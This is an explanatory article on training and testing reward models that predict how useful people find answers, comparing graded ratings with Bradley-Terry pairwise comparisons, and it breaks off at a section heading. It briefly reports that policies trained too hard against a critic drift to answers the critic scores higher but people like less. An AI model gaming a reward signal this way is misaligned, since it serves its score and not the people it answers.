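# Training a critic to predict how useful people find an answer, and keeping its test data separate

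## What a critic of usefulness is and how it is trained and tested

A critic is a model that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how useful people would judge the answer to be, meaning how much they think it helps the person who asked. Most of the literature calls it a reward model because it was first used to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a system tries things and shifts towards whatever earned a high reward. Developers train critics on people's judgements of usefulness, then use the critics' scores to train chatbots, choose among several drafts of an answer, and compare language models.

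A critic is needed because people are slow to score answers. A program can often check a sum or a piece of code against a known solution or a set of tests, but no program can check whether a page of advice helped the person who asked for it, so somebody has to read it. This is impractical in reinforcement learning, because the policy (the language model in training) keeps writing new answers that need scores, often over thousands or millions of batches, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

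The solution is to have people judge a small sample, train a model to predict their judgements, and use its predictions for everything else. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) did this for Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds a pair. Their judgements covered less than 1% of what the agent did, and an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, where the training data took thousands of labeller hours. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to requests of every kind. The resulting models, InstructGPT,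 were the direct forerunners of ChatGPT.

### Two other meanings of the word

A critic of usefulness learns from fixed human labels and scores finished answers. Reinforcement learning has long used "critic" in a different sense. In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy and the critic is a value function, which estimates how much more reward the policy will collect from the current point, which for a language model is a half-written answer. A value function usually learns from the policy's own latest attempts, so its training targets change as the policy changes.

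A single training run can use both. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari players with an actor-critic algorithm whose rewards came from a separate model of human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues initialized their value function from a copy of the reward model, which has probably made the terms easier to confuse.

Some researchers also use "critic" for a model that writes criticism. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to point out flaws in summaries, and labellers who were shown these critiques found about 50% more flaws. A standard critic of usefulness instead gives only a number.

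### From judgements to a score

Each data point consists of a prompt, one or more answers to it (usually from a language model), a labeller, and the label that the labeller gives. Suppose someone asks "How do I descale a kettle?" and there are three answers, A, B and C. Three people rate each answer from 0 to 4. Separately, ten people compare A with B and ten compare B with C.

| Answer | Ratings from three people | Votes in comparisons |
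|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3, 4 | beats B in 7 of 10 |
| B | 3, 3, 2 | beats C in 9 of 10 |
| C | 1, 2, 0 | |

None of the people rating answers in this table owns the kettle, and raters usually aren't the people who asked. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their labellers were not the users who wrote the prompts, and could misread what a user wanted. Ratings also depend on the written instructions. The same researchers told labellers to put helpfulness first when they made training labels, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. So a critic predicts what certain people would choose under certain instructions, and its predictions track the asker's actual benefit only as well as those people's choices do.

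The model itself is an ordinary language model with its last layer changed. A language model turns the text it reads into a long list of numbers at each position, the hidden state, and its last layer converts that list into a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To make a critic, developers remove this layer and put in a much smaller one that outputs a single number, normally computed from the hidden state at the end of the answer:

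$$r_\theta(x, y) = w \cdot h_\theta(x, y) + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the hidden state after the model has read both, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights of the new layer. These weights typically start out random, so the first scores are meaningless. Training on the labelled answers then adjusts the new layer and the language model beneath it to reduce the error between scores and labels. If the labels are ratings, the error can be the squared difference between score and rating. If they are comparisons, it is usually the Bradley-Terry loss, which uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict the probability that a labeller prefers one to the other.

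Critics overfit easily, meaning that they learn to reproduce their training labels without getting better at predicting new ones. Lambert says the most common practice is to train for a single pass over the data. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together and treated each as separate evidence, the critic overfitted within one pass. Keeping each prompt's comparisons together in one training step prevented this.

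A generative critic instead keeps the language model's ordinary last layer and writes out a judgement before the score. The simplest version is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare answers. Lambert reports that generative critics tend to do worse than single-number critics on tests of critics. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of critics for mathematics, code and other reasoning, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find the opposite in some direct comparisons that start from the same base model. The best design may well depend on the task, but generative critics take longer to produce each score.

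### What people do with the score

Reward models get their name from their use in training a policy. The policy writes an answer, the critic scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This stage of InstructGPT's training used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. A penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, because a critic is reliable only on answers that resemble the ones people labelled. Stiennon and colleagues tested weaker penalties using an early version of their critic. As the penalty weakened, the summaries improved at first, then got worse, and eventually the critic's scores tended to be higher for the summaries people liked less.

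Developers can also select from the policy's output without changing the policy. In best-of-n, they sample n answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. They can filter training data the same way, by repeating this for a whole set of prompts and training the next model on the answers they keep.

Critics are also used for evaluation, where the score itself is the result. For summaries, the older automatic measure was ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from their ordinary fine-tuned models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the models they had trained with human feedback. Their critics agreed with labellers 62% of the time on the latter. The InstructGPT team used critic scores to choose which version of a fine-tuned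 model to keep, and even to judge which of two authors had written the better introductory prompt for GPT-3 after an hour of trying. For their main results, they used human labellers and prompts from customers who appeared nowhere in the training data.

A wrong score that misleads training or selection leads to a bad answer, which somebody may read and object to, but there may be no later step at which anyone notices a wrong score in an evaluation. The critic used for evaluation therefore needs to be independent of the model under test, because a policy trained to maximize a critic's scores will score well with that critic whether or not people like its answers. The critic also needs to be tested on data kept out of its own training, because a critic trained on the test prompts and their labels may simply reproduce those labels.

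### Measuring the critic

Developers split their labels into training, validation and test data. They fit the critic's weights to the training data and use the validation data to choose settings, such as how long to train. They keep the test data out of both steps, then report the critic's score on the test data. The validation score tends to be too high to report, because someone who tries fifty versions and keeps the one that scores best on the validation data has partly selected for luck.

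A random split often fails to keep the test data separate. One customer may send the same request twenty times with small changes, and a random split would scatter the variants across the training, validation and test data. Ouyang and colleagues split by user instead, so that nobody in the training data appeared in the other two sets. They also removed near-duplicate prompts that shared a long opening and took at most 200 prompts from any one user.

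The most common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the critic gives the preferred answer the higher score. A critic that guesses gets 50%. The maximum is harder to determine because labellers disagree. In the kettle example, the best possible critic scores A above B and B above C. Its scores match 16 of the 20 votes, or 80%, because three votes on one pair and one on the other favour the lower-scored answer.

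The highest accuracy a critic can reach can be above the rate at which labellers agree with each other, though people often treat the two as the same. If 70% of people prefer A to B, two people drawn at random agree only 58% of the time, but a critic that always sides with the majority matches a random person's choice 70% of the time. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they were interchangeable, the highest possible accuracy was between about 73% and 84%, depending on how evenly the disagreement was spread over the pairs. Critics from that project reached 72.4% on labellers whose judgements they had trained on, and 69.6% on a group of labellers held out of training. The small drop suggests that the critics would also work for new labellers of the same kind, but these figures don't show how much more accurate the critics could have been.

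In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) put the accuracy ceiling of older test sets at 60 to 70%, because labellers disagree. To avoid this problem, they built RewardBench from pairs in which one answer is better for a reason someone can verify, such as a bug in the other, so a good critic should be right every time. The leading open critic in the paper scored 96.9% on the ordinary chat pairs and 74.3% on a group of older preference sets. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the labels came from.

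Pairwise accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, but two other measures take this into account. Correlation with ratings measures how closely the scores rise in step with the grades people gave, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose one critic scores the kettle answers 3, 2 and 1, and another scores them 9, 1 and 0. Both have the order right, but the first correlates with the average ratings at 0.99 and the second at 0.84. The second correlation is lower because that critic scored B almost the same as C, and the people who rated them did not.

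A critic is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Critics that learn from comparisons can be checked for this, since Stiennon and colleagues, among others, treat the difference between two answers' scores as the log odds that a labeller prefers the first to the second. If labellers prefer A to B about 70% of the time and B to C about 90% of the time, a calibrated critic would predict roughly those percentages. A critic that gave 99% to both would have the same pairwise accuracy but be far too confident. Christiano and colleagues guarded against a version of this overconfidence by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a steady rate even when the better choice is obvious.

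Any of these averages can hide a specific fault. The larger critic of Stiennon and colleagues was biased towards longer summaries, though its overall figure barely showed this. When labellers made small edits to improve summaries, the critic scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. For improvements that made the summary shorter, its rate fell to 62.6%, against 76.4% for people.

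A critic with a good average can also fail in use. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy on isolated pairs may not reflect how a critic performs in best-of-n or reinforcement learning. For example, a critic that ranks 16 answers perfectly, except that it puts the worst one on top, gets 105 of the 120 pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5%, but best-of-16 returns the worst answer.

Anyone who builds a critic must therefore decide which labels to collect and how to check that the critic works on cases that were not in its training data. The labels can be grades like the 4, 3 and 4 that A received, votes like the 7 in 10, or verdicts on explicit criteria, such as whether the answer says how long to leave the descaler in.

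## The case for graded ratings and regression

Suppose a developer has ten answers to each of 10,000 prompts and wants to keep those good enough to train the next model on. The developer needs a score that means the same thing for every prompt, because keeping only the best answer to each would discard good answers to some prompts and keep bad answers to others. Supporters of graded ratings argue that a critic can learn such a score only from labels that describe one answer by itself. A preference for A over B doesn't show whether either answer is good, but a rating of 3 out of 4 places A on the same scale as answers to other prompts.

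Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, which presents a set of rated answers from Nvidia, make the argument mathematically. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. So anyone can take a critic $r$, choose any function $f$ of the prompt, and define a second critic:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)$$

When a critic is trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, adding the same offset to all its scores for that prompt doesn't change the loss, because the offset cancels when one score is subtracted from another. A score of 4 on one prompt therefore need not mean a better answer than a score of 2 on another. The trained critic does settle on some offset for each prompt, and it may be a sensible one, but the loss doesn't require it to be. When a critic is trained on ratings, a wrong offset moves its scores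 away from the labels and increases the error.

How much this matters depends on the use. The offset cancels in best-of-n, when a developer compares two models' average scores on the same prompts, and in some kinds of reinforcement learning. For example, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, sampled four answers to each prompt and judged each one against the average score of the other three, which removes anything the four scores share. The case for ratings is strongest where no second answer to the same prompt is available, or where the best available answer may still be too poor to use.

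### What squared error learns

A regression critic learns to reproduce ratings. If $s_i$ is the rating that a labeller gave to answer $y_i$ for prompt $x_i$, training minimises the average squared error over $N$ ratings:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i) - s_i\big)^2$$

To see which score this favours, take a single answer and suppose the critic could give it any number $c$. Write $\bar{s}$ for the average rating that labellers would give this answer to this prompt. The expected error then splits into two parts:

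$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c - s)^2 \mid x, y\big] = (c - \bar{s})^2 + \mathrm{Var}(s \mid x, y)$$

The second part is the labellers' disagreement, which the critic can't change. The first part is zero when $c = \bar{s}$, so the best score the critic can give is the average rating for that prompt and answer.

In the kettle example, the average ratings are 3.67 for A, 2.67 for B and 1.00 for C. The gap between B and C (1.67) is larger than the gap between A and B (1.00). A critic that predicted all three averages perfectly would still have a mean squared error of 0.37, because people rated the same answer differently. A real critic only approximates the averages, since it uses the same weights for every answer and has usually seen few ratings of each.

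Averaging hides the difference between a mediocre answer and a divisive one. Suppose a fourth answer, D, gets ratings of 4, 4 and 0, perhaps because it recommends a descaler that ruins one person's kettle. Its average is 2.67, the same as B's, although nobody gave B less than 2. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that trained critics with a single output gave similar scores whether labellers agreed or split.

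The average also depends on the spacing between grades. Squared error treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 0 to 1, though no labeller has said they are equal. An answer that three people grade 3, 3 and 3 averages 3.00, which is higher than D's average. If a top grade were really worth 6 on the same scale, D would average 4.00 and rank above that answer, even though the labellers had chosen the same grades.

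### How HelpSteer2 collects and uses ratings

HelpSteer2 is the best-documented attempt at this approach. Most of its prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Each of the 10,681 prompts has two answers, mostly from language models. Labellers graded every answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For helpfulness, 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful.

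At least three labellers graded each answer. If their helpfulness grades differed by more than two points, two more labellers graded it, and the team kept the three sets of grades that agreed most closely. Labellers graded the two answers to a prompt one after the other, because Wang, Dong and colleagues had found that this gave better calibrated grades. But this meant a labeller had usually just read the other answer, so the grades are less independent of comparison than the theory suggests.

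The team measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. It is 0 when labellers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For helpfulness, it started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the instructions, removed unreliable labellers and kept the closest three sets of grades, and to 0.791 after they dropped every prompt on which the remaining grades differed by more than two points. That last step removed about 10% of the samples. Part of the final agreement therefore comes from discarding grades and prompts on which labellers disagreed, and the final data contain few answers like D for a critic to learn from.

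The critic's new last layer produces a number for each of the five attributes instead of a single number, and training minimises the squared error on all five. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that the separate outputs protect against the length bias that Stiennon and colleagues found in their critic of summaries. A critic that learns only which answer won may treat length as a sign of quality, because longer answers are often better. Giving verbosity its own output means the critic can score length separately from quality.

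The five outputs have to be combined into one score before a policy can train on them. Wang, Dong and colleagues added 0.65 times helpfulness, 0.8 times correctness and 0.45 times coherence. They chose the weights that best separated better from worse answers on RewardBench prompts, so RewardBench is a less independent test of the combined score. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, searched for the weights that ranked the most pairs correctly in a separate validation set.

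Training a critic on helpfulness alone is simpler and avoids the problem. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one critic on all five attributes and another only on helpfulness, starting from the same language model. The helpfulness-only critic scored 93.0% on RewardBench and the five-attribute critic 92.4%. The small difference could easily be noise, and it is not evidence that the extra attributes improve accuracy. Their main benefit is probably that a person can see why an answer scored badly.

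Wang, Dong and colleagues also say ratings make training efficient because a grade contains more information than a binary preference, but their results make it hard to believe this is the main explanation. A critic built on the Llama 3 70B model scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, but only 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which used the same five attributes and scale. Training on HH-RLHF, an older set of comparisons, gave 73.9%. HelpSteer had one labeller per answer, and weaker models wrote the answers, so data quality seems to have mattered far more than format. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues later matched the data, the best regression and Bradley-Terry critics performed about equally well.

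### Score ranges and thresholds

The clearest practical difference is that regression scores are easier to interpret. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that these scores typically stay between 0 and 4, the range of the training labels, so a developer can read a 3 as "mostly helpful". Their best Bradley-Terry critic gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.50 to 2.654, so a developer couldn't tell from a score of −5 alone whether an answer was good.

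The score of −33.50 is an extreme case, since the team made this critic by extrapolating beyond the weights that training reached. But the same problem can occur without extrapolation, because a Bradley-Terry loss doesn't set upper or lower limits on scores or fix a zero point.

A fixed scale allows absolute thresholds. The developer with 10,000 prompts can keep every answer that scores above 3, which may mean keeping eight answers to one prompt and none to another. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues say that Bradley-Terry scores are safe only for relative filtering, such as keeping the best of ten answers to each prompt. They therefore recommend regression critics for filtering training data, but they still prefer Bradley-Terry critics for reinforcement learning, where their most accurate critic was a Bradley-Terry model.

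Wang, Bukharin and colleagues call regression scores "well-calibrated" because the scores fall in the right range and each grade has a stated meaning. This is weaker than calibration in the usual sense, since a critic that gave every answer 2.9 would also stay in range. To justify a threshold of 3, a developer should collect fresh ratings of answers that the critic scored close to 3 and check that those ratings average about 3. The check needs to cover different kinds of prompt, because a critic could score answers about poetry too high and answers about tax too low and still be right on average.

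### Harsh and lenient labellers

An obvious objection is that people use scales differently. One labeller's 3 may be another's 4, even when they would put the answers in the same order. *ELQA* (2022), a study of questions and answers about English, gives this reason for converting ratings to z-scores. The z-score of a rating is the number of standard deviations by which it lies above that labeller's own average:

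$$z = \frac{s - \mu_a}{\sigma_a}$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of labeller $a$'s ratings. Suppose the same three people rated all three kettle answers:

| Answer | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average rating | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 | 1.00 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 | 0.32 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.33 |

The z-scores keep the same order as the raw ratings but change the gaps. The ratio of B's lead over C to A's lead over B rises from 1.67 in the raw ratings to about 2.4 in the z-scores. Person 2, who used only grades 2 and 3, now has as much influence as person 3, who used most of the scale.

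Normalisation can also remove real differences in answer quality. If one labeller happened to receive worse answers than the others, their low average is correct, and subtracting it is a mistake. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) points out that normalisation also assumes all raters deserve equal trust. Expert raters may look harsh because they catch errors that others miss. Normalising works best when each labeller rates many randomly assigned answers.

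Z-scores treat the grades as evenly spaced quantities, just as squared error does. *ReasonEdit* (2026), on judging edited images, uses percentiles instead. It replaces each grade with the midpoint of the percentile range that the grade covers for that labeller. If a labeller gives the top grade to half of all answers, that grade covers the 50th to the 100th percentile and counts as the 75th. If another labeller gives it to one answer in ten, it counts as the 95th. *ReasonEdit* then averages the percentiles from different labellers and maps the average to the matching point on a standard normal curve. With only one labeller, the 75th percentile would become 0.67 and the 95th would become 1.64. A regression critic trains on these values.

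All of these corrections have a drawback for anyone who chose ratings because they are absolute. After normalisation, a score of 1.00 means "well above what this labeller usually sees" rather than "mostly helpful". *QoNext* (2025) normalised 15,768 ratings of model answers, then rescaled the z-scores to run from 1 to 5 again. Rescaling restores the range, but not the meaning that the instructions gave each grade. HelpSteer2 keeps that meaning by using clearer instructions and several labellers per answer, but this costs much more.

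Differences in harshness don't explain all disagreement between labellers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of Korean-speaking labellers graded answers from 1 to 5 with a rubric, a reference answer worth 5 and half an hour of training. They gave the same grade only 52.2% of the time and were more than two points apart 17.1% of the time. They agreed most on the worst answers and least on the best ones. Shifting one person's grades up or down can't fix this pattern, which is a problem for critics that grade strong language models, because those models' answers are mostly at the top of the scale.

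### Treating grades as ordered categories

Statisticians would raise a different objection: a grade is a category with a place in an order, like "small" or "large", and subtracting one from another has no clear meaning. Ordinal regression answers it by learning where each category begins and ends. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use the standard formula, in which a critic's score $r$ and a set of increasing thresholds $\zeta_k$ give the probability of each grade or lower:

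$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - r), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

If the thresholds between the grades 0 to 4 are −2, −1, 0 and 3, an answer with a score of 1 has a 61% chance of a grade of 3 and a 12% chance of a 4. Grade 3 covers a range of scores three times as wide as grade 1 does, which makes a 4 hard to get. Training fits the thresholds and the critic's weights together to make the labels people gave as probable as possible, without assuming that the steps between grades are equal.

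Afsharrad and colleagues applied the method to preference strength, using seven labels from "much worse" to "much better" and replacing $r$ with the difference between two answers' scores. They tested six methods on twelve combinations of three language models, two training sets and two test sets. Their best version had the highest average in seven of the twelve, which is good but less consistent than they claim. Fitting thresholds to an already trained critic worked poorly, predicting the exact label for at most 16.1% of held-out pairs, against 29.7% when the critic and thresholds were trained together.

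They also corrupted the training labels by moving them one level. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, even with every label moved, because the thresholds had moved too. Giving each labeller their own thresholds might therefore be another way to deal with harsh labellers, although the experiment didn't test that.

A distributional critic predicts how likely each grade is, without assuming a formula that ties the grades to one score. It can represent the difference between B and D, since it would put D's probability at both ends of the scale. *Diverging Preferences* trained such critics on the full range of individual HelpSteer2 grades, and they identified divisive answers better than critics that predicted only an average and a spread.

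### A critic with nine grades

The ordinal probabilistic reward model, from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), predicts a distribution over grades and is trained on comparisons. Like a generative critic, it keeps the language model's ordinary last layer, but it doesn't write a judgement. The model reads the prompt, the answer and some instructions. The method then gets the probabilities of the nine grades by taking the model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the next token and rescaling them to add up to 1.

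To train on a pair, the method computes the chance that the preferred answer $y_c$ would get a strictly higher grade than the rejected answer $y_r$ if each drew a grade from its own distribution:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p(s \mid x, y_c) \sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p(t \mid x, y_r)$$

Suppose there are only three grades, and the preferred answer has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 of getting a 1, 2 and 3, while the rejected answer has probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The preferred answer gets the higher grade if it gets a 2 and the rejected answer gets a 1, or if it gets a 3 and the rejected answer gets a 1 or 2. The probability of this is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.57. Training increases it by moving the preferred answer's probabilities towards the top grade and the rejected answer's towards the bottom.

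Pairwise comparisons alone don't determine what a grade of 7 means. The model's instructions and earlier training on text give the scale some initial meaning, but a loss based on wins and losses only trains the model to grade the winning answer above the losing one. The researchers therefore added coarse absolute labels. An answer labelled bad should get a grade from 1 to 3, a normal one 4 to 6, and a good one 7 to 9.

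The simplest version of this method counted only outcomes in which both grades fell in the right regions. When a good answer was compared with a normal one, grades of 7 and 6 counted as much as grades of 9 and 4, so training did not push the grades further apart. "Region flooding" corrects this by enlarging the set of outcomes that count into a triangle. Without it, accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.9 percentage points on a benchmark whose answers can be checked for correctness.

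The results support the distribution more clearly than the absolute quality labels. When the researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with a Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. Adding the quality labels to that model raised two of its four benchmark scores and lowered the other two, including RewardBench. The researchers blame noisy labels, since an AI system had supplied most of those for general prompts and people had made only simple corrections. In a separate role-play experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model and finer manual labels, the overall score rose from 68.1 to 70.2.

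The absolute quality labels did make the grades easier to interpret. On RewardBench answers sorted into the three quality levels, adding the labels to training on pairs reduced the average gap between the critic's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%. Experts also chose 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad answers, and adding the labels moved most scores for the good answers to 7 or above and most scores for the bad ones to 3 or below. But such obvious cases don't show whether a 5 and a 6 differ reliably.

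To get a single score, the method averages the nine grades weighted by their probabilities, which again assumes that the grades are evenly spaced. A developer who only needs a threshold can avoid this assumption by using the probability of a grade of 7 or higher.

### Ties

Coarse scales give many answers the same grade. When Wang, Dong and colleagues turned their ratings into preferences and dropped the pairs rated equally helpful, 7,221 of roughly 10,100 training pairs remained. Labellers can also make a scale coarser by rarely using some of its grades. In the pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), labellers graded research questions from 1 to 5, and over 85% of the grades were 1 or 5.

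A regression critic can still learn from tied answers, because each grade is a separate training example. It also outputs a decimal, so two answers seldom get exactly the same score. But the grades don't capture differences that are too small for the scale. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness grades, labellers who compared the two answers consistently preferred one of them.

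Using more of the available information can break some ties. Three labellers grading from 0 to 4 can produce 13 different averages if the averages aren't rounded. The same applies to critics that predict a probability for each grade. The nine-grade critic's accuracy fell by 8.7 to 17.5 points when the researchers used its most probable grade instead of the weighted average, mainly because so many answers then tied.

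*Z-Reward* (2026), on judging generated images, describes a more direct remedy. Labellers first grade each image against a rubric, then compare images for the same prompt that received the same grade, and move those they can tell apart up or down by half a point. This gives finer labels on an absolute scale, but the half-point adjustments depend on comparisons with other images, and the critic has to predict them when it is given only one image at a time.

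## The case for pairwise comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), the main attraction of comparisons is that people often find it far easier to state a preference than to give calibrated scores. A labeller who can't decide whether an answer deserves a 2 or a 3 can often still say whether it is better than another answer.

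Pairwise comparisons also don't require labellers to share a rating scale. A harsh labeller and a lenient one who prefer the same answer give the same label, so there is no need to correct for harshness. Labellers can still choose between two excellent answers that might both get the top rating.

Many uses of a critic need only the order of the answers. In best-of-n, a critic that ranks the answers to each prompt correctly always returns the best one, whatever scores it gives them. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a critic needs only this "order consistency". That claim seems too strong for reinforcement learning, where the size of the gaps between scores affects how much training changes the policy.

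A vote records only which answer won, so developers need a model of how scores lead to votes. Nearly all of them use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default for training critics on pairs.

### From scores to votes

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a positive strength $p$ and assumes that the odds of a labeller preferring A to B are $p_A$ to $p_B$. The last layer of a critic can output any number, including negative ones, so developers work with the logarithm of the strength, $r = \ln p$. Substituting $p = e^r$ and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives the usual form:

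$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The same formula follows from a model of noisy perception. Suppose each answer has a fixed latent score, a true score that nobody observes directly. A labeller perceives each score with a random error $\varepsilon$ and picks the answer that seems better, which is A whenever $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < r_A - r_B$. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the probability of picking A is exactly $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. This model assumes that all labellers see the same underlying quality and that their votes differ only because of noise.

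In the kettle example, A beat B in 7 votes of 10 and B beat C in 9 of 10. The gaps that reproduce these votes are:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{7}{3} = 0.85, \qquad r_B - r_C = \ln\frac{9}{1} = 2.20$$

Nobody compared A with C, but adding gaps means multiplying odds, so the model predicts that A would beat C with odds of 7/3 × 9, or 21 to 1, a probability of about 95%. A, B and C have strengths of 21, 9 and 1.

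In the ratings, the same gaps are 1.00 and 1.67, so B's lead over C is 1.67 times A's lead over B, compared with 2.6 times in the Bradley-Terry scores. The two needn't match, because a Bradley-Terry gap measures how reliably people choose one answer over another, while a rating gap measures how much better they say it is. Suppose two answers are identical except that one has a typo, and 99 people in 100 prefer the clean one. The Bradley-Terry gap is ln 99, or about 4.6, which is more than twice B's lead over C, even though the typo hardly affects how useful the answer is.

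Suppose ten people do compare A with C, and A wins only 8 times. No three scores can produce 70%, 90% and 80%, because the first two percentages force the third to be 95%. The scores that make all 30 votes most probable predict 62%, 82% and 88%, so each prediction is about 8 points off. The order is still A, B, C, so the critic's pairwise accuracy doesn't suffer, but its predicted probabilities are wrong for every pair. Luck could easily explain a mismatch of this size with ten votes a pair, but with a thousand the developer would have to conclude that the model doesn't describe these labellers.

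### What the loss does to easy and hard pairs

To train a critic, developers choose the weights that make the observed votes most probable, which is the same as minimising the average negative logarithm of their probabilities. With $y_c$ for the preferred answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one in each of $N$ comparisons, the loss is:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(\Delta_i), \qquad \Delta_i = r_\theta(x_i, y_{c,i}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_{r,i})$$

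A critic that gave the actual winner a 95% chance pays 0.05, and one that gave it a 5% chance pays 3.0. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap $\Delta$, and the slope of the loss determines how hard it pushes:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \Delta}\big[-\log \sigma(\Delta)\big] = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

The push equals the probability that the critic gave to the wrong outcome. It is 0.12 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.50 when the scores are equal, and 0.88 when the preferred answer scores 2 points lower. Easy pairs therefore soon have little effect on the critic, and training concentrates on the hard ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the push as largest for pairs with similar scores, but by its formula the push is larger for pairs that the critic ranks in the wrong order.

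This is a problem when labels are wrong. If a labeller clicks the wrong button on an easy pair, a good critic looks badly mistaken, and training pushes it towards the false label with close to the maximum strength.

Disagreement between honest labellers is less of a problem. If 70% of votes go to A, the upward push on A's lead, Δ, averages 0.7 × (1 − σ(Δ)) and the downward push averages 0.3 × σ(Δ). They balance when σ(Δ) = 0.7, so the loss is lowest when the critic is calibrated, just as squared error is lowest at the average rating. If all the votes go to A, a larger lead always makes them more probable, so no finite lead is best. Many data sets have only one vote per pair, which makes every pair unanimous. A critic trained on them gives sensible percentages only because it uses the same weights for similar pairs that went different ways, and because training stops early.

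The push on the score gap is not the whole story, because training acts on the critic's weights. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) shows that the size of the update also depends on the distance between the hidden states of the two answers. For the weights $w$ of the last layer, the gradient is:

$$\nabla_w L = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,(h_c - h_r)$$

The update is large when the two answers' hidden states are far apart, as when one answer refuses a dangerous request and the other complies. Two solutions to a problem that differ by one wrong step may have nearly the same hidden states, in which case the update is small even when the critic ranks them in the wrong order. The loss gives more weight to pairs that are hard for the critic, but the critic may learn little from the subtlest of them.

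### Scores without a zero

Wang, Dong and colleagues, who argue for ratings, point out that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the likelihood of the votes, because the constant cancels in every difference. A data set with 10,000 prompts therefore has 10,000 constants that the votes can't determine. The constant $b$ in the critic's last layer is a special case. It adds the same amount to both answers' scores, so the gradient of the loss with respect to $b$ is always zero.

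Statisticians usually remove the ambiguity by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores of all the items add up to zero. For the kettle answers, this gives A 1.30, B 0.45 and C −1.75. But zero then means "average for this set of answers", so if another question got three superb answers, at least one would still score zero or less. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their critic's scores by a single constant so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. This fixes the general level of the scores but doesn't change the offsets between prompts.

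A developer who needs to compare answers across prompts can score a reference answer to each prompt and subtract that score from the new answer's score, which cancels the offset. The difference gives the predicted chance that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. If the reference answers are much better for some prompts than for others, comparing these differences across prompts will still be misleading.

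### Preference strength, rankings and ties

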